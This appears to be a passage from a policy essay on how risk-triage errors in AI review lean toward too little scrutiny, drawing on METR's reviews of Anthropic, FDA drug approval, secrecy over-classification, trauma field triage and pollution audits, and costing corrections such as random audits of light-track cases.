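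METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, gives more direct evidence that a developer may have underrated its models' danger. For this review, METR examined the danger of AI automating research and had access to much more of Anthropic's private data. It again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, so a model can cross it without being likely to cause a disaster. Missing the crossing would use up some of that time.

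Outsiders can't easily settle whether the models crossed it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially for a company worried about the speed of AI progress. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it could disagree about what it meant.

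## Do sorting errors lean toward too little scrutiny, and can the lean be corrected?

A developer that places its own model below a threshold saves itself work, and so does a team that describes its own system as low-risk. If most sorters have this incentive, their mistakes won't cancel out, and the light track will contain more dangerous cases than it would from honest mistakes alone. But some sorters have the opposite incentive. American officials, for example, have for decades marked documents as secret that could safely be public.

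### Why errors would lean toward the light track

The team that wants an AI system usually bears the burden of a high rating. It fills in the long form, waits for the board and may get a refusal. A low rating puts no such burden on the team at the time, and if the system later goes wrong, most of the harm falls on other people, such as benefit claimants.

Rechecking also tends to correct only the errors toward too much scrutiny. In the worked example, triage sent 7 dangerous and 19 harmless proposals to full review and left 3 dangerous ones on the light track. Full review will show that most of the 19 are harmless, and the office can send them back down. Nobody looks hard at the light track, so the 3 dangerous proposals stay there. Most of the officers' original errors were overcautious, but most of the errors that remain are dangerous proposals that get too little scrutiny. Anthropic's survey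 about Opus 4.6 had a similar flaw, because the company followed up only the answers that pointed to a higher rating.

The officers may also wrongly conclude from their results that triage is too strict, and respond by flagging fewer proposals. Reviewers find a danger in 5.4 of the 26 flagged proposals, so about 21 look like false alarms. On the light track they find 0.2 of the three dangers, so in most years the officers hear of no misses. A wrongly refused benefit could eventually correct that impression, but only if the claimant complains and somebody traces the refusal to the rating.

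### Regulators who fear the visible victim

Drug approval is the classic case in which officials have reasons to be too strict. The sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies, mostly in Europe, and in 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. An official who approves another thalidomide will see the victims on the news. Patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them, so they don't blame the official.

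The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law in a 1973 study. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman found that the law and the FDA's procedures halved the number of new drugs each year without reducing the share that didn't work. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. If he was right, the heavier review delayed good drugs without getting better at stopping useless ones.

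The estimate depends on how many drugs companies would have launched under the old rules, which nobody could observe. A history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that approvals of innovative drugs fell from about 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70. If the law halved the number, there would have been 34 a year without it, so other causes must explain the drop from 50 to 34. A critic could reasonably ask whether other causes, such as companies having already made the easy discoveries, explain more than that. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, published a comment on the study. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave to attempts to measure whether the FDA was too strict.

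More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* concluded that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The faster approval fits the idea that blame drives strictness, since everybody could see people dying during the wait in the pandemic. But none of these studies tested officials' motives directly.

### Officials who over-classify secrets

Better evidence on motives comes from government secrecy. Goitein (2023), in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, told the US Senate that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer admits to having disciplined subordinates who mishandled secrets, even by accident, but never one who over-classified.

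The high label is also quicker to apply, because a busy official can classify a document by habit but has to read it carefully to decide that it is safe to release. The results can be absurd. The US Navy kept a report on shark attacks secret until 1958, although the report included a museum magazine's article about sharks near New York. In 2006 a diplomat marked as confidential a description of a typical wedding in Dagestan, a Russian republic.

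It is hard to say how much of the secrecy is unnecessary. Goitein cites one former official who thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets and another who put over-classification at 50%. Both were guessing, and Goitein works for a group that campaigns for less secrecy. When members of the public asked agencies to review particular documents in 2021, the agencies released all or part of them about 99% of the time. But people choose which documents to ask for, and releasing even one paragraph counts as a partial release.

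Officials over-classify documents partly because they fear punishment, but also to hide embarrassments, win fights with other agencies, or make their own work look important. Over-classification therefore isn't always excessive caution, and it can be dangerous. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that unnecessary secrecy had stopped agencies from sharing what they knew.

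### Who pays for the high rating

Marking a document secret takes an official almost no effort, while triggering a full AI review puts a heavy burden on the team responsible. This difference alone can make sorting errors in AI review lean the opposite way from errors in secrecy classification.

Suppose a full review takes 50 hours of staff time in total and, if the system is dangerous, prevents harm worth 1,000 hours. The organisation should want a full review whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. Now suppose a missed danger has a one-in-five chance of being discovered and traced to the person who sorted the case, and that the consequences for that person would be as bad as losing 500 hours. A team leader who has to spend 40 hours on a full review will choose it only if the chance of danger is above 40%. A central officer who spends one hour on the referral will choose it whenever the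 chance is above 1%.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Best for the organisation | Team leader's choice | Central officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Light track | Light track | Full review |
| 20% | Full review | Light track | Full review |
| 50% | Full review | Full review | Full review |

Whether missed dangers are discovered and traced to the team leader affects the leader's choice as much as cost does. If they always were, the leader would choose full review above 8% instead of 40%, even if the form stayed the same.

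Sorters will probably err toward the light track when they want the project, pay for the review and are unlikely to hear about a high-risk use they missed. They will probably err toward full review when other people pay and they would be blamed for a disaster. Most sorting of AI uses in agencies and companies looks more like the first situation. The timing of US agencies' decisions to drop high-impact labels fits this account but doesn't prove it.

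Lawyers might push toward the stricter label, because a client is more likely to blame them for a fine than for extra paperwork. But an organization can also take a legal precaution without accepting the label, as the New York employer did when it published a bias audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't apply.

A high rating can even earn money. American hospitals may charge a fee when they call out a trauma team for a badly injured patient. *Hospitals Charged CMS for Trauma Team Activations That Did Not Comply*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 107 of 125 sampled Medicare claims for such call-outs broke the rules, and estimated the rate for all claims at 77%. Much of this may be poor record-keeping rather than over-rating for profit. The Trauma Center Association of America says that frequent failings included missing records of a warning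 before the patient arrived, and a missing record does not show that the patient's injuries were minor.

### A system that chooses its lean

Trauma experts, unusually, have said openly which error they prefer. Ambulance crews have minutes to decide whether an injured person needs a trauma centre, which has specialist teams ready, or can go to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the American targets. Crews should take no more than 5% of seriously injured patients to ordinary hospitals ("undertriage"). To stay within that limit, they may take up to 35% of patients with lesser injuries to trauma centres ("overtriage"). Experts prefer overtriage because seriously injured adults are about 20% less likely to die in hospital if they go to a top-level trauma centre.

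Other sources state the second target differently. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a Korean study, puts it at 25–30%, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* puts it at up to 50%. Such figures are easy to confuse because people can measure overtriage in two ways. Among 28,494 patients in Ontario, Canada, 12% of those with minor injuries went straight to a trauma centre, but 53% of the patients who went straight to a trauma centre had only minor injuries. An AI office should say which measure it is using, since the worked example's triage flags only 10% of harmless proposals, yet harmless proposals make up 73% of its full reviews.

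Crews fall well short of the main target. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found 14% to 34% undertriage and 12% to 31% overtriage, so crews stayed within the limit for unnecessary trips but missed several times as many serious cases as the target allows. Undertriage was much worse in Ontario, where Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, found that 63.5% of severely injured adults went first to a hospital without a trauma centre, even though more than 80% of the population lives within an hour of one.

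The missed patients often don't look badly hurt. Half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 24% of severely injured patients in 2023 were not met by a trauma team. Thirty-eight of those patients died, 37 of them after low-energy falls, such as a fall at home. A checklist designed around car crashes and stab wounds can easily miss a pensioner who tripped on a rug. An AI triage form designed around facial recognition and medical diagnosis might similarly miss a scheduling tool that causes claimants to miss appointments and lose their benefits.

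Even so, hospitals can at least discover these errors, because they soon learn how badly hurt each patient was. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to review how often they call out a team unnecessarily and how often they fail to call one. The College released a new edition in October 2026 that takes effect a year later. Norway's registry publishes undertriage results only for hospitals that systematically search for missed patients. Without that rule, a hospital that never looked would appear to have a perfect record.

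Some AI researchers have borrowed the idea of deciding in advance which way errors should lean. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) tested software that advises people how urgently to seek care. Before analysing the results, the researchers set limits of 5% for missed urgent cases, 15% for missed non-urgent ones and 30% for unnecessary escalation. They based the strictest limit partly on trauma care because their own field had no agreed standard.

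An AI review office that copied the trauma targets without adding hours would catch fewer dangerous proposals. With 10 dangerous proposals and 190 harmless ones, missing 5% of the dangerous ones and over-flagging 35% of the harmless ones would put about 76 in full review. If the office still had only 400 hours, each would get about 4.5 hours instead of 12, and reviewers would catch 4.1 of the dangerous proposals, down from 5.6. With about 975 hours, they could spend 12 hours on each and catch 7.4. Caution costs trauma centres money too, and the American College of Surgeons reports an estimate that a top-level centre spends about $10 million a year on being ready.

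### How to look for missed danger

An office can estimate what its light track is missing by giving a full review to a random sample of that track's cases. The sample has to be random because staff who choose the cases will choose ones that already look suspicious or are easy to check.

An office that checks a random sample of 100 light-track cases and finds none dangerous can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. If a share p of light-track cases is dangerous, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. In a light track of 10,000 cases, a 3% rate would mean 300 dangerous systems.

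| Cases reviewed, none dangerous | Highest plausible rate | Possible dangerous cases among 10,000 | Reviewers' time at 12 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 360 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 1,200 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 3,600 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 12,000 hours |

These limits are correct only if a full review always detects danger. In the worked example, a 12-hour review detects it 78% of the time, so the limit for 100 clean cases rises from 300 dangerous systems to about 380.

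If 1% of light-track cases were dangerous, an audit of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the track was safe. Finding two would suggest about 200 in the whole track, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700. Somebody could still fix those two systems and use them as examples for the people who sort cases.

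An office can get more from the same hours by sampling more heavily where a miss would do the most damage. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases affect the public, 100 clean reviews among those 2,000 would put the number of dangerous ones at no more than about 60. The office should still sample a few of the other 8,000, or it will learn nothing about systems that someone has wrongly described as internal.

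Auditing is harder for small offices. In the worked example, ten audits would use 120 of the 400 hours and have only a 16% chance of including any of the three missed dangers. If those hours came out of full review, reviewers would catch about one fewer danger that year. With three audits instead of ten, they would catch only about 0.25 fewer on average. Several offices could pool their results over a few years to get a usable estimate.

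### Five corrections and what they cost

The time estimates below are for the worked example, where reviewers have 400 hours for 200 proposals. They are based on the assumptions that sorting a proposal takes 15 minutes, a full review takes 12 hours, and 20 teams a year ask for a lower rating, with each request taking an hour to consider.

| Correction | Extra hours for reviewers | Extra burden on teams |
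|---|---|---|
| Send doubtful cases up, as far as the trauma targets | 575 | 50 more teams go through full review |
| Have somebody without a stake do the sorting | 50 | Answering the sorter's questions |
| Make ratings expire every year | 44 | A short form each year |
| Demand reasons and a second signature for downgrades | 20 | A written argument from 20 teams |
| Audit ten light-track cases at random | 120 | Full review for ten teams, whose systems can keep running |

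**Sending doubtful cases up** for closer review is the most expensive correction, and it works only when the people sorting the cases have doubts. The officials who exempted Macondo had none, and an ambulance crew without doubts would still miss the frail woman with a bruise after a fall. As secrecy classification shows, the rule can also produce too many high ratings if nobody counts the unnecessary ones. It makes most sense where dangers are severe and cases are few, as with frontier models.

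**Removing the sorter's stake** in the outcome is the correction with the best evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had another agency recheck 20% of their readings without warning. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

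False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so nobody can separate the effect of independence from the effects of the rechecks and better pay. A second visit can also confirm whether a pollution reading is right, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether software "materially influences" a decision.

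An AI office could randomly assign sorters from another department and pay for their time from a central budget. The sorters would need to understand the system, and like the central officer, they might flag too many uses as high-risk if the office blamed them only for the ones they missed.

**Expiring ratings** would catch systems that have changed since their last review, including those whose owners didn't think the change mattered. Sorting also gets less accurate when nothing obvious has changed. After Ontario introduced new triage criteria in 2015, undertriage immediately fell by 15.2%, but then rose by 2.4% a year. At those rates, about 70% of the improvement would be lost after five years.

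Secrecy rules show how an expiry date can fail. Since 1995, presidential orders have required most secrets to lose their protection automatically after 25 years. But Goitein says that agencies insist on reviewing the documents first, and that only about half of those they review become public. An expiry date works if the rating lapses when nobody acts. An AI system would have to stop running on that date unless somebody had sorted it again, which would give the team a strong reason to send in the form.

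**Written reasons and a second signature** take little effort if they are required only for downgrades, but there is little evidence that they work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011) describes a proposal to make officials write a short explanation each time they classify something, on the theory that they would classify less if they had to justify it. The proposal called for a pilot to test this. Requiring written reasons for a low AI risk rating would apply the same theory to discourage low ratings. A second signer may approve without checking, as many users of coding agents seem to do when an agent asks for permission. Making downgrades harder also gives teams more reason to describe a system from the start in a way that avoids a high rating.

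**Random audits** can catch errors even when the sorter has no doubts and the team doesn't admit that its system has changed. They also make misses more visible, which lowers the team leader's threshold in the earlier example. Gujarat's surprise rechecks are encouraging but were only one part of the package. Organisations seem reluctant to audit themselves. In 1994 an American commission proposed that each agency appoint an official to sample its classified documents and identify who had over-classified them, but the government never adopted the idea. In 2017 almost a quarter of the relevant agencies weren't reviewing their classified documents, although the rules required them to.

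### Corrections that drive people away

Sending doubtful cases to the long review is the correction most likely to make teams avoid review again, because it puts many harmless projects through that process. In the worked example, it raises the number of dangerous systems caught from 5.6 to 7.4, provided the office gets 575 more hours. But if about a quarter of the teams with dangerous systems stopped submitting them, the number caught would fall back to 5.6, and the office would be spending more than twice as many hours as before.

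Annual expiry could have a similar effect if each renewal or small vendor update required a full reassessment. A 15-minute check that leads to more work only when the answers have changed would avoid most of that. Independent sorting adds little paperwork, but a team that could count on rating its own AI use low-risk may choose not to submit it once someone outside the team does the rating.

Random audits should put off the fewest people, since most light-track teams would never face one and the rest could keep their systems running during the review. An office could begin with audits, then send doubtful cases to full review only for certain kinds of tools. If the audits kept finding danger in scheduling tools, for example, it could send doubtful scheduling tools to full review without changing the process for the newsletter team.
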